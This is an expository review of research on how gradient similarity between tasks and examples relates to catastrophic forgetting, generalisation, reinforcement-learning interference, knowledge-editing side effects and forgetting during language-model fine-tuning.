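Similarity here is a third measure, ranging from −1 to 1, that combines how much the tasks' inputs overlap with how much their rules agree. Between 1 and the threshold, the changes don't affect the answers on A, but the network fails on new examples of B even though it fits B's training data perfectly. Above the threshold, the network learns B properly but forgets part of A.

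When 5% of the pixels in handwritten digits were shuffled between tasks, the similarity was 0.81 and the predicted threshold load was 1.51. With 15% shuffled, the similarity was 0.56 and the threshold was 3.19. The forgetting calculated from the full theory set in abruptly at these loads, and networks trained by gradient descent showed qualitatively the same regimes. This is a good check of the threshold formula against the full theory, but a looser check of whether the formula locates the threshold in ordinary training.

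For tasks with negative similarity, the threshold is infinite, so at any load above 1 the network forgets nothing, but only because it never learns task B in a way that generalises. Ibrahim's short runs had a milder version of this problem. An experiment that compares gradient conflict with forgetting therefore also has to report how well the network learned task B, or a severe conflict can look harmless.

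### Where the pattern changes

Forgetting does not always peak at intermediate similarity. When Lee and colleagues replaced their smooth hidden units with ReLU units, the peak disappeared fairly quickly, and forgetting instead decreased steadily as the tasks became more similar.

The effect of task similarity on forgetting also depends on the number of weights. *The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Overparameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting* (Goldfarb, Evron and colleagues, 2024) examines linear regression with a second task that keeps the first task's answers but randomly rotates a fraction r of the input dimensions. If the model has far more weights than independent examples, the worst-case forgetting is r²(1 − r)², which is zero at r = 0 and r = 1 and greatest at r = 0.5. This expression equals Hiratani's formula for identical readouts with a = 1 − r. If the model has only as many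 weights as independent examples, the worst-case forgetting is 2r, so it increases as the tasks become less similar. In neural networks trained on images with shuffled pixels, the effect of similarity depended on network size in the same way.

A more recent experiment also found no peak. In *Formalizing Forgetting* (2026), a network learned a first task, four others, and then a final task that shared some of its classes with the first. The fewer classes these two tasks shared, the more the network forgot.

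Experiments like these can show that the cosine has the right sign for clearly compatible and clearly contradictory tasks and puts a series of tasks in roughly the right order, but not that the order stays the same in a large network. They all used images, synthetic data or simple games, and even there the ranking of moderately similar tasks changes with the type of hidden unit and the number of weights per example. Language models also differ in this ratio, and in the experiment by Marek and colleagues, the amount of text per weight determined whether gains in Spanish came with losses in English. Two tasks that don't interfere in a small experiment could therefore interfere in a language model, or vice versa.

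## Interference between examples of a single task

Two examples of the same task can also pull a network's weights in opposite directions, so training on one can undo what the network learned from the other. Keeping the overlap between their gradients small reduces this interference, but if they hardly overlap, a step on one example can't help the network with the other, and networks in that state often memorise their training data.

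### Stiffness

Fort, Nowak and colleagues (2019), in *Stiffness*, called a pair of examples stiff if a small gradient step on one lowers the loss on both, and anti-stiff if it lowers one loss and raises the other. For a small enough step, whether a pair is stiff or anti-stiff depends only on the sign of the inner product of the two gradients. They defined sign stiffness as the average of this sign over many pairs, and cosine stiffness as the average cosine of the angle between the two gradients. A sign stiffness of 0.6 means that 80% of pairs are stiff and 20% are anti-stiff.

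They trained image classifiers on four datasets, froze the weights at various points during training, and computed the gradients of about 500 images, or 3,000 for the dataset with 100 classes. They compared gradients between two training images, between two validation images (kept out of training), and between one of each. The mixed pairs bear most directly on generalisation, because they estimate whether a step on a training image also helps with an unseen one. All three kinds of pair gave very similar results.

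At the start of training, a step on one image helped only with images of the same class. As training went on, stiffness within classes stayed high and stiffness between classes rose. Once the networks began to overfit, both fell towards zero, and a step on one image no longer reliably helped even with other images of its class. The same drop occurred between pairs of training images, so Fort and colleagues suggested using stiffness to decide when to stop training.

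Stiffness also reflected relationships between classes that were not in the training labels. A network trained on the 100 separate classes reached a test accuracy of about 60%. The dataset also sorts these classes into groups of five related ones, but the network was not given these groups. Pairs of examples from the same group were still stiffer than average pairs, though less stiff than pairs from the same class.

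Within a class, stiffness fell as the distance between two images' pixel values grew. Fort and colleagues fitted a straight line to this trend and recorded the distance at which the line reached zero. This distance shrank during training, so a training step on one image helped a smaller neighbourhood of images around it. It was also shorter at higher learning rates, even among networks with the same training loss.

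The inner product of two examples' gradients is the product of their errors and the tangent kernel, which explains part of the pattern. With two classes and a single output, the error is the predicted probability minus the label, 0 or 1, so all examples of a class have errors of the same sign. The inner product for two examples of the same class therefore has the same sign as the kernel. If stiffness within classes falls to zero, the kernel no longer has a consistent sign within classes, and small errors alone can't cause that.

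The errors for examples of different classes have opposite signs, so a positive kernel produces conflict, but the opposition weakens as the number of classes grows. If a network considers all C classes equally likely, the cosine between the error vectors of two examples from different classes is −1/(C − 1), which is −0.5 for three classes and −0.11 for ten. This probably explains why Fort and colleagues found negative stiffness between classes when they fine-tuned BERT, a language model, on a three-class task about pairs of sentences. BERT's stiffness between classes started below zero and rose towards zero, while the image classifiers had no consistent stiffness between classes at the start.

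### Averages over pairs, and an intervention

An average of signs or cosines over pairs ignores the sizes of the gradients, as does an average of cosines over layers, so it can be positive while the average inner product is negative. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) makes a similar objection, and adds that leaving out each example's pairing with itself becomes arbitrary when a dataset contains near-duplicates. Chatterjee and Zielinski found further evidence that gradient alignment and generalisation are connected, but wrote that "this connection is complicated" (quoted in *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior*, 2022).

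A correlation between stiffness and generalisation also doesn't show which causes the other. Szolnoky and colleagues intervened by adding a penalty meant to keep the network's output gradients similar, then trained on digits with randomly corrupted labels. With 60% of the labels corrupted, a network without the penalty peaked at a test accuracy of 73.7% and ended at 37.3%, while one with the penalty ended at 88.4%. With correct labels, the network with the penalty reached 95.2%, about the same as with dropout, a standard method that disables random connections during training.

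This is good evidence that the penalty discourages memorisation. But the penalty sums the kernel values of each example with itself, so it does not compare different examples. Some of the benefit may come from shorter output gradients rather than more similar ones.

### Reinforcement learning and old estimates

In reinforcement learning, successive observations resemble each other, and the agent's changing behaviour determines what it observes next. Training on each new observation can therefore disturb estimates that the network learned earlier.

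Temporal-difference (TD) learning trains a network to estimate the total future reward from each state the agent can be in. After each action, it moves the estimate for the previous state towards the reward just received plus the network's estimate for the new state, so the training targets change as the network learns.

Liu, White and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a practical measure of interference for reinforcement learning*, trained an agent in one room for 10,000 steps, in a second room for 70,000, and then in the first again. The input included the room number, so learning one room did not have to interfere with the other. Nevertheless, a network trained with the RMSprop optimizer never recovered its best behaviour in the first room, and one trained with Adam relearned it more slowly than a new network would have. An agent using separate, hand-designed features for each room lost no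 performance.

Separate features solve this problem because knowledge of one room is useless in the other. Most tasks are not like this.

### Opposite patterns in two kinds of learning

*Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning* (Bengio, Pineau and Precup, 2020) defines interference as the inner product of two gradients, which can be positive (constructive) or negative (destructive). Because the loss changes with the agent's behaviour, the paper mostly measures the inner product of output gradients, which is the tangent kernel.

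To make the comparison fair, Bengio and colleagues turned image classification into a game. The agent starts with an 8 × 8 window on an otherwise hidden image, and at each step it either moves the window to reveal more or guesses the class. They also trained ordinary classifiers with the same architecture on the same images. They varied the size of the networks and the number of training images, and compared the kernel with the generalisation gap, the difference between performance on training and test images.

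TD agents with a smaller kernel had a larger gap when there were enough training images, whereas classifiers with a smaller kernel had a smaller gap. Bengio and colleagues concluded that TD learning tends towards solutions that resemble a lookup table, in which a gradient step on one state barely affects the others.

The evidence for this contrast is uneven. With all network sizes and training-set sizes pooled, the correlation was above 0.9 for classification but too weak to show a clear trend for TD learning. Regression experiments, in which a network predicts a number, gave mixed results. The number of training images also determined most of the gap in nearly every experiment, so the pooled correlations may partly reflect its effect on both quantities.

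The classification result also seems to contradict Fort and colleagues, whose overfitted classifiers had the least stiffness. Bengio and colleagues suggest that gradients lengthen as a network overfits, so the inner product of two gradients can grow while their cosine similarity shrinks. A classifier can therefore show low interference by inner product because its gradients are short, even if they don't point in unrelated directions.

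Bengio and colleagues found more direct evidence in Atari games. They updated a network on one moment of a game and measured the change in TD loss for moments up to 30 steps before and after it. When the targets came from a fully trained agent, the loss also fell for moments within about 10 steps. With Q-learning, a form of TD learning, the gain was less than a tenth as large and extended over fewer steps. With RMSprop and plain gradient descent, it was slightly negative.

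### Why moving targets discourage sharing

One explanation Bengio and colleagues offer is that the errors of neighbouring states often have opposite signs. Suppose there are no rewards and the network's estimates for successive states are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, so that each is too low by 1 compared with the next. If the estimates are instead 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2, the errors are just as large but alternate in sign. When the kernel between these states is high, a step that raises one estimate raises all of them, which is wrong for half of the states in the second case. On Ms. Pac-Man, agents with both a high kernel and frequent sign changes performed much worse than the others.

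In one variant of TD learning, the programmer can base the targets less on the network's own estimates and more on the rewards that followed. The less the targets depended on these estimates, the more similar the gradients at neighbouring time steps became.

Lyle, Rowland and colleagues derived a second explanation in *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Suppose a table holds one estimate per state, and the average error at the next state is always m times the error at the current one. TD learning then shrinks the error at a rate of 1 − γm, where γ is the weight given to the next state's estimate. With γ = 0.99, an error that is the same in every state (m = 1) shrinks at a rate of 0.01, while one that flips sign at each step (m = −1) shrinks at 1.99, about 200 times faster. TD learning therefore fits sharp differences between neighbouring states long before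 it fits the overall level of the estimates, so a network trained on these early targets learns to distinguish between states.

Lyle and colleagues took an optimizer step on each state in a set and recorded how the step changed the estimates for all the others. They called the number of independent patterns in these changes the update rank. The rank is highest for a lookup table and 1 for a network with a single weight. Because the measure uses real optimizer steps, it reflects Adam's updates, which differ from the raw gradients.

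In Atari games with frequent rewards, the update rank rose well above its initial value during training, but it stayed low when the agents received no rewards. On a set of games with randomly generated levels, networks trained only with TD learning had a higher update rank early in training than networks trained to choose actions directly.

Lyle and colleagues then trained new networks to copy the finished agents' behaviour, which gave the copies fixed targets from the start. In several games, the copies did much better than the originals on unseen levels, though the benefit varied greatly between games. This is consistent with their explanation, although a new network with fixed targets could generalise better for other reasons.

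*Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation* (St-Arnaud, 2026) extends the fixed-kernel theory to TD learning with changing batches and targets. It derives an exact formula for how the estimates evolve in a very wide network, but tests the formula only in a small grid world.

### Measuring damage instead of overlap

The tangent kernel can't show whether an update on one example helps or harms another, because it omits the errors. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Mitigating Interference in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore measured interference directly. After each update, they computed the average change in squared TD error over a stored sample of past experience, and counted any increase as interference. This measurement needs no backward pass and includes the effect of curvature. To keep the target behaviour stable,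 they held the agent's policy fixed for 100 to 400 steps at a time. They then averaged interference over the worst 10% of these periods, because a few bad periods can ruin an agent whose average interference is low.

They compared this number with the drop from an agent's best earlier performance in two classic control problems, balancing a pole and swinging one up. Interference correlated strongly with the drop in performance across the 360 agents that used target networks, which are frozen copies of the network that supply the targets. Another 360 agents without target networks were so unstable that the measure was of little use, since many had learned nothing that an update could damage. Agents with larger hidden layers had more interference and larger drops.

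Liu and colleagues also tried to reduce interference. They used a method called Reptile to train the network so that errors would be low after several future updates, and this worked well in agents without target networks. Directly maximising the inner product of gradients worked much less well. But Reptile also approximately maximises inner products between the gradients of different batches, so the comparison doesn't cleanly separate the two ideas.

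Their result is compatible with that of Bengio and colleagues. Liu and colleagues counted only harmful changes, while Bengio and colleagues measured how far any change spreads. A network in which changes spread further can generalise better and also undergo more harmful changes. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) studies the same spreading under the name churn. In an agent that learns both values and a policy, unintended changes in one bias the updates of the other. A method that reduced churn improved learning in a range of environments.

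### Too little overlap and too much

Reducing churn is useful up to a point, but a network needs some churn to generalise. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) states that "networks with zero interference between states will not extrapolate at all". Low gradient similarity between two examples is therefore desirable only if what the network learns from one would not help it with the other.

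Too much overlap is also a problem. *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (2024) examined networks that had lost the ability to learn new things, computing the tangent kernel between every pair of inputs in sets of 64. In three networks that had lost this ability for different reasons, the kernel values between different inputs nearly followed a few simple patterns. If they all followed a single pattern, a step on any input would shift all the other outputs in the same proportions, so the network would have trouble changing one answer without changing the rest.

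### Pairs of examples in language models

Researchers have made similar comparisons in language models trained by reinforcement learning. A common method, GRPO, samples several answers to each question, then makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. *BPPO* (2026) compared the gradients of 16 answers to the same maths question in a model with 1.5 billion weights, using only the largest entries of each gradient. Gradients were much more similar between two correct answers, or between two incorrect ones, than between answers to different questions. The gradients of a correct and an incorrect answer had low or negative similarity.

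GRPO's scoring probably causes this, because it gives correct and incorrect answers weights of opposite sign, much as the two classes in a binary classification task have errors of opposite sign. Two answers to the same question share much of their wording, so making one more likely tends to make the other more likely too. Negative similarity here can therefore indicate that the answers are closely related.

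In *GUPO*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the gradients of different questions in the same batch. Of 563 pairs, 262 (46.5%) had a negative cosine, close to the roughly 50% expected from unrelated gradients. They also took one training step from the same starting point with each of many batches and measured the improvement on a fixed validation set. The batches with the most conflict had a lower median improvement, and some made the model worse.

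If the gradients of eight examples each have length 1 and every pair has a cosine of 0.1, their average has a squared length of about 0.21. If the cosines are −0.1, it is about 0.04. With plain gradient steps, the first-order gain on the batch is proportional to this squared length, so it is more than five times smaller in the second case, even though the step still helps with all eight examples.

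## Predicting the side effects of editing facts in language models

Knowledge editing changes one fact in a language model by altering a few of its weights, without retraining it. It provides a clean test of gradient similarity because each edit has one intended effect, and researchers can check which other answers changed. In these tests, the cosine similarity between two facts' gradients is a reasonable guide to how strongly editing one fact affects the other, but a poor guide to whether that effect is harmful.

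Suppose a model completes "Leonardo DiCaprio is a citizen of" with "the United States", and someone edits it to answer "Syria". To be consistent, the model should also say that he speaks Arabic, but its answer for his mother's name should not change. Changes in other facts after an edit are called ripple effects. The term first covered only changes that an edit logically requires, but researchers now also use it for unwanted ones.

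### How an edit changes the weights

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced ROME, an editing method that treats one weight matrix in a middle layer of the model as a memory. The activations entering the matrix are the key, and the output vector is the stored value.

To make the DiCaprio edit, ROME runs the model on short random texts that end in his name and uses the average activation at the name's last token as the key. It then searches for an output vector that makes the model answer "Syria" but barely changes how it completes "Leonardo DiCaprio is a". It changes the matrix so that the key produces this vector, disturbing the other stored pairs as little as possible. A later method, MEMIT, extends this to many facts at once.

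Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built the RippleEdits benchmark to test what else an edit changes. Four of its six kinds of test cover facts that should change, such as those that follow logically from the edit, and two cover facts that should stay the same, such as unrelated facts about the same person. The researchers counted only successful edits, and only questions that the model had answered correctly before the edit.

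Three editing methods averaged between 38% and 66% accuracy across models and sets of edits. On GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion weights, they preserved only 34% to 39% of the unrelated facts about the edited subject. Stating the new fact in the prompt, without changing the weights, worked better than any of the three methods.

### The GradSim indicator

*Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposed predicting which facts will change together using GradSim, the cosine similarity between the gradients of the probabilities of two facts' pre-edit answers. For example, it compares the gradient of the probability of "United States" after "Leonardo DiCaprio is a citizen of" with the gradient of the probability of "English" after "Leonardo DiCaprio speaks". The gradient of an answer's probability points in the opposite direction to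 the gradient of the usual loss on that answer, so GradSim equals the cosine similarity between the two facts' loss gradients.

They reasoned that a fact's gradient shows which weights the fact depends on, and that facts stored in similar weights will respond similarly when those weights change. The first-order approximation supports only part of this. If a short gradient step makes "United States" less likely, a positive GradSim means that "English" becomes less likely too, but not that "Arabic" will replace it.

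Qin and colleagues tested GradSim on GPT-2 XL and LLaMA2-7B, a model from 2023, with ROME and MEMIT as the editors. They mostly used the RippleEdits questions about popular subjects, which the models were more likely to know about. They measured success in three ways:

- the share of 50 sampled completions that contained the correct new answer;
- the gain in that answer's log-probability;
- the same gain divided by the gain on the edited fact itself.

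GradSim correlated positively with success across models, editors and measures, with a Pearson correlation of up to 0.85. The data points formed two clusters, which the researchers attributed to successful and unsuccessful edits. Two clusters can produce a high correlation even if GradSim predicts little within each one, so 0.85 may overstate how well it ranks individual facts.

### Facts that should not change

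The correlation held for the four kinds of test in which facts should change. For the two in which facts should stay the same, Qin and colleagues found no significant correlation between GradSim and the change in the answer's log-probability. They took this to confirm that GradSim is specific to ripple effects. It is also a serious limitation for predicting damage, because the facts that should stay the same are the ones an edit can damage.

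The problem is clearest with a fact and its negation. After GPT-2 and LLaMA models were edited to complete "Leonardo DiCaprio is a citizen of" with "Syria", they also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The likelihoods of the original and negated statements rose together almost linearly. The cosine between their gradients was very high, even though the edit made the models contradict themselves. The paper's abstract wrongly lists negation among the failures with very low GradSim.

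Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, found the same failure with nine editors. On one dataset of false facts, edited Llama 3 models with 8 billion weights gave the new answer to 96–98% of ordinary questions and 67–77% of negated ones. After edits of the form "X is not Y", the models answered "Y" to 76–86% of ordinary questions. On another dataset, however, the models gave the new answer to only 4–8% of negated questions, though the edits worked less often there.

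According to *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026), language models often ignore negation even without editing, for example by completing "An animal that cannot fly is a" with "bird".

Qin and colleagues also found that edited models sometimes answered "Syria" when asked which language DiCaprio speaks. In these cases, the edited fact's gradient was much more similar to the gradient for "Syria" than to the gradient for the correct answer, "Arabic". In Baichuan, a Chinese and English model, edits made in one language rarely carried over to questions in the other, and GradSim between the languages was mostly near zero. This fits the idea that GradSim measures coupling, since facts with low GradSim did not change together even when they should have.

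The researchers state that their results are correlations and do not establish that gradient similarity causes ripple effects.

### Comparing activations instead of gradients

*CLARE-ty Amid Chaos* (Baser, Yildiz and colleagues, 2026) compared GradSim with CLaRE, a simpler indicator that requires no gradients. CLaRE is the cosine similarity between the model's activations for two facts, taken at the last token of each fact's subject in a single layer about a third of the way through the model.

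They collected 11,427 facts and, for each of three models, chose 1,000 pairs consisting of a fact to edit and a control fact. They then applied five editors and measured two changes in the model's output on the control fact: the overall shift in the logits (the raw scores the model gives to every possible next token) and the absolute change in the log-probability of the original answer. The table shows the range of rank correlations across the five editors. A rank correlation is 1 if the indicator puts the pairs in exactly the right order and 0 if there is no relation.

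| Model | Measure | GradSim | CLaRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Logit shift | 0.54–0.56 | 0.85–0.92 |
| GPT-2 XL | Change in log-probability | 0.53–0.56 | 0.75–0.82 |
| GPT-J | Logit shift | 0.63–0.69 | 0.86–0.92 |
| GPT-J | Change in log-probability | 0.51–0.60 | 0.80–0.85 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | Logit shift | 0.39–0.47 | 0.80–0.88 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | Change in log-probability | 0.31–0.47 | 0.70–0.80 |

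CLaRE did better in every comparison, and GradSim did worst on Llama 3, the newest of the models. The size of the correlations needs some caution, though, because Baser and colleagues chose the pairs to cover a wide range of logit shifts, which usually produces higher correlations than a random sample would. Their layer-by-layer analysis also gives lower CLaRE correlations for the logit shift in Llama 3 (0.62 to 0.71) for what they describe as the same pairs, although these are still well above GradSim's.

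CLaRE was on average 2.7 times faster and needed 2.9 times less peak memory. For Llama 3, it stores about 16 kilobytes per fact, while a full gradient takes 32 gigabytes. Storing all 11,427 facts would take about 190 megabytes with CLaRE and 370 terabytes with GradSim. Randomly projecting the gradients to fewer dimensions would remove most of the storage gap, but each fact would still need a backward pass.

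### Why activations predict these edits better

The way these editors work favours CLaRE. ROME's change to the weight matrix W is a rank-one update, meaning that every row of the change is a multiple of the same vector. That vector depends only on the key and on a matrix C, which records how activations vary over ordinary text. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, used this to derive what happens to any other fact. If δ is the change in the layer's output for the edited fact, k\* is its key and k is the other fact's activation vector, then

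change in the layer's output for the other fact = p × δ

p = (k\* · C⁻¹k) / (k\* · C⁻¹k\*)

If p is 1, the other fact's output moves exactly as much as the edited fact's, and if p is 0, it doesn't move. The formula uses only the other fact's activations, whereas GradSim also depends on its backpropagated errors, because gradients combine the two. The errors affect whether the other fact's answer becomes more or less likely, but not how far the layer's output moves.

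Suppose the activations are (2, 1) for DiCaprio and (2, 0) for Kate Winslet. If C is the identity matrix, p is 4/5 = 0.8, so the edit moves the layer's output for Winslet 80% as much as for DiCaprio. If the first entry is usually large for everyone, so that C is diagonal with entries 4 and 1, p falls to 0.5. CLaRE uses the plain cosine, which is 0.89 in both cases, so it only approximates p. Hu and colleagues found that in the last layer of two Llama models, the angles between facts' activations clustered around 90° after correcting for C, but not before.

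GradSim was also at a disadvantage because Baser and colleagues computed it from the gradients of the whole model, while ROME changes one matrix. Using only the gradients of the edited layer would be a fairer test and take far less storage. These results don't show that activations would predict forgetting better than GradSim after ordinary fine-tuning, which usually moves weights in many layers along their gradients.

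The formula also explains the failure with negation. Language models of this kind process text from left to right, so the activations at "DiCaprio" are identical in "Leonardo DiCaprio is a citizen of" and "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of". The edit therefore adds the same vector to both, and later layers would have to undo its effect when they process "not". The activations are also the same in "Leonardo DiCaprio speaks" and "Leonardo DiCaprio's mother is", provided the model splits the name into the same tokens. An indicator based only on these activations can't distinguish a fact that should change from one that should stay the same.

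Hu and colleagues report that in the first layer of four models, p was above 0.95 for Vladimir Mayakovsky and Vladimir Bukovsky, and reached 1.00 in GPT-J. According to the formula, editing that layer to make French one man's native language would do the same for the other.

### The size of a change and its direction

Both measures in Baser and colleagues' test leave out the direction of change. The absolute change in log-probability is 1.39 whether the probability of a control fact's correct answer falls from 80% to 20% or rises from 20% to 80%. The fall is damage and the rise is an improvement, but an indicator scores equally well for predicting either. CLaRE's high correlations therefore show that it predicts how much an edit will affect an answer, not whether the effect is harmful.

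This could also explain why GradSim correlated with the size of changes here but not with the signed changes in facts that Qin and colleagues expected to stay the same. If an edit makes the answers to some of these facts more likely and others less likely, the signed changes can cancel out even when the strongly coupled facts change the most.

Even for the size of a side effect, a high CLaRE score indicates only a risk of a large change. Baser and colleagues found little change in control facts with CLaRE scores below about 0.7 and sharply larger changes above it. In GPT-J, the fact of DiCaprio's citizenship had a score above 0.7 with 1,178 other facts. But when they edited GPT-2 XL to make London the capital of Denmark, the log-probability of Stockholm as the capital of Sweden changed by only 0.07, despite a score of 0.88 between the two facts.

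Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, measured wanted and unwanted changes separately. They applied five editors to GPT-J and checked the facts related to each edit. On average, the edited models gave the right new answer for 63% of the facts that should have changed and lost the correct answer for 65% of the facts that should have stayed the same.

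The researchers then divided the edits into three groups by gradient cosine, using only the weights of the edited layer. For most editors, edits with higher cosines spread to more of the facts they should change, but the link between cosine and damage to other facts was weaker. Damage increased when the activations of the facts to be preserved were closer to those of the edited fact, most clearly when those facts were tightly clustered. These results are also correlations, but they agree with those of Qin and colleagues.

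The wanted changes were most common when activations were moderately close and could become rarer when they were very close. Huang and colleagues attribute this decline to related facts needing different new answers. For example, the answer about DiCaprio's citizenship should become "Syria" and the answer about his language should become "Arabic", but the edit adds the same vector to the layer's output for both questions.

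## Predicting what a language model forgets during fine-tuning

Unlike a knowledge edit, ordinary fine-tuning changes most of a model's weights over many steps, and it can damage anything the model learned before. Three studies tested whether measurements like gradient similarity can predict what a model will forget, and their results seem to disagree. In the first, forgetting occurred mostly on the questions with the most negative gradient inner products. In the second, the inner product had almost no correlation with forgetting. The third built a first-order model that was nearly perfect for small weight changes, but every forecast of forgetting based on it failed. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the training data, the size of the weight changes and the optimizer.

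### Questions the model already answers correctly

Yang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights and Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion, all from 2024, on multiple-choice questions. The questions came from four datasets covering general knowledge (MMLU), medical exams (MedQA), school science (ARC-C) and common sense (CSQA). The questions a model got right became its mastered set. The researchers then used plain gradient descent to train each model for 25 passes on the questions it got wrong, and counted the mastered questions it now got wrong.

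Before fine-tuning, Qwen 1.5B answered 877 of the MMLU questions correctly and 678 incorrectly. Afterward, it got 168 of the 678 right but 188 of the 877 wrong, so its overall accuracy fell slightly.

For the mastered questions, Yang and colleagues computed the inner product with the gradient of the new material. They took the questions with a negative value, ranked them by size, and compared the most negative third with the least negative third. These are some of the forgetting rates:

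| Model and dataset | Least negative third | Most negative third |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, MMLU | 1.4% | 48.9% |
| Qwen 7B, MMLU | 0.9% | 36.0% |
| Qwen 7B, ARC-C | 0.0% | 5.1% |
| Llama 1B, CSQA | 10.1% | 100% |
| Llama 3B, MedQA | 11.1% | 12.6% |

The contrast is large in most of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, though it nearly vanishes for Llama 3B on MedQA. The useful signal here is the size of the inner product, not its sign. In the first row, each third contains about 280 questions, so about 840 of the 877 mastered questions had a negative inner product. The model forgot at most 188 of them, so predicting forgetting from the sign alone would have been wrong more than three times out of four.

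The ranking may also partly reflect the model's confidence in each answer. A question that the model barely gets right has a high loss and usually a long gradient, which makes a negative inner product more negative. A small change to the model can also make that answer wrong. Yang and colleagues used the inner product rather than the cosine and did not compare it with the model's confidence, so their experiment can't separate the two explanations.

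### Conflict weight by weight

Yang and colleagues also examined the inner product one weight at a time. They call a weight "conflicting" if its term in the sum is negative and "collaborative" if its term is positive. For Qwen 1.5B on MMLU, 52.3% of the weights were conflicting, and their terms added up to −1,851. The terms of the other 47.7% added up to +692, for a total of −1,159. Across the models and datasets, conflicting weights typically made up 50% to 75% of all weights.

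The share of conflicting weights is not very informative on its own, because two unrelated gradients would have opposite signs in about half of their entries. For Qwen 3B on CSQA, only 47.1% of the weights were conflicting, but the inner product of the gradients was still negative. Weights can also switch between conflicting and collaborative during training. After Qwen 1.5B trained on one dataset, the number of collaborative weights for that dataset fell by 8% to 12%, while the numbers for the other three datasets rose by 9% to 24%.

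Their method, Collaborative Parameter Learning, freezes the conflicting weights and updates the rest. Take the gradients (3, 4) for the mastered questions and (3, −4) for the new ones. The two terms are 9 and −16, so the method freezes the second weight and steps along (3, 0). The inner product of this update with the mastered gradient is 9 instead of −7. All the terms that remain are zero or positive, so a short enough step cannot raise the average loss on the mastered set. (Methods that project the update to a right angle with the old gradient only hold that loss level, to first order.)

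When Yang and colleagues used the whole mastered set to choose which weights to freeze, the models forgot none of that set on any of the four datasets and learned at least as many new answers as with ordinary fine-tuning. The result held under Adam, for which the method compares the gradient on the mastered set with Adam's update. With ordinary Adam fine-tuning on MMLU, Qwen 1.5B learned 647 of the 678 new answers and forgot 203 old ones. With freezing, it learned 648 and forgot none.

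Zero forgetting is less surprising than it sounds. The questions that measured forgetting were the same ones whose gradients decided which weights could move, so every step on the new material was also, to first order, a step that helped the old questions. A fairer test used part of the mastered set to choose the weights and the rest to measure forgetting. For Qwen 1.5B, the forgetting rates on the held-out part were:

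| Dataset | Ordinary fine-tuning | Replay of the available part | Freezing conflicting weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 26.0% | 14.4% | 10.9% |
| MedQA | 50.4% | 20.4% | 11.6% |
| ARC-C | 10.4% | 3.0% | 1.9% |
| CSQA | 22.8% | 6.8% | 4.4% |

Freezing the chosen weights cut the number of forgotten questions by 58% to 82% compared with ordinary fine-tuning, and the model learned slightly or considerably more new answers. Replay prevented less forgetting than freezing, and the model learned fewer new answers. This is better evidence than the ranking into thirds because the experiment changed the conflict and measured the effect on forgetting. However, the old questions were of the same kind as those used to choose which weights to freeze. When the researchers reworded the questions with templates not used in training, the model forgot 98 mastered MMLU questions with freezing, compared with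 263 with ordinary fine-tuning.

### Eighty-five tasks and 140,000 passages

Jin and Ren (2024), in *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations*, tested prediction on a much wider range of material. They worked mainly with OLMo, an open model from 2024 whose pre-training text is public, so they could check how fine-tuning affected the model's grasp of that text. They fine-tuned a fresh copy on each of 85 tasks, including translation, summarisation and question answering, for 1,000 steps with eight examples per step. They then measured the rise in loss on 141,876 passages of pre-training text. This produced a table with a row for each task and a column for each passage, about 12 million entries.

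For the OLMo model with 1 billion weights, they compared these entries with several indicators computed without measuring the forgetting. The correlation was 0.061 for the inner product of the task and passage gradients, with the sign chosen so that a positive correlation means successful prediction. Similarity of wording and similarity of the model's activations did no better, at −0.049 and 0.021.

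The most informative result comes from an indicator that multiplies the passage's gradient by the actual change in the weights over fine-tuning. This product is the first-order estimate of the rise in loss, but it scored −0.003, which makes it useless for predicting forgetting. Unusual optimizer steps can't explain the failure, because the indicator already includes the steps. Either the loss must have curved between the starting and final weights, or the passage gradients at the start were too small or too noisy to use. Jin and Ren also compressed the gradients by random projection, which may have hidden a weak relationship.

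The gradients at the start of fine-tuning did not predict forgetting, even though forgetting was highly repeatable. When Jin and Ren repeated eight of the tasks on the 7-billion-weight OLMo with a different random seed, the two sets of results correlated at 0.94.

A much simpler description did fit, in which forgetting is the product of one number for how fragile the passage is and one number for how destructive the task is. A task with a score of 2 would then raise the loss by 0.2 on a passage with a score of 0.1, and by 0.6 on one with a score of 0.3. This rank-1 description accounted for more than half of the variance in the table. Adding two more such products, for a rank-3 matrix, raised the share (R²) to about 0.69 or more for the OLMo models.

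This doesn't refute the first-order account, because, as Jin and Ren point out, the inner product of a passage's gradient with a weight change is also a sum of products, one for each weight. The attempt to get the right factors from the gradients at the start of fine-tuning is what fails. Fragility also doesn't fully explain forgetting, especially in newer models. In a comparison over 19 tasks, a rank-3 matrix fitted the forgetting of the older Pythia and MPT models with an R² above 0.88, but the R² was only about 0.75 for OLMo 7B and 0.65 for OLMo 2.

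Jin and Ren used the table to predict what a model would forget when trained on a new task. They measured forgetting on just 30 passages and estimated the rest from the patterns in earlier tasks, much as a shop predicts a customer's preferences from those of similar customers. For an instruction-tuned OLMo, they predicted which correct answers would become wrong with an F1 score of 58 out of 100, compared with 6.4 for random guessing. F1 combines the share of predicted errors that actually occur with the share of actual errors that were predicted. But on the 1-billion-weight model, the best of these methods was barely more accurate than adding one number for the task and one for the passage.

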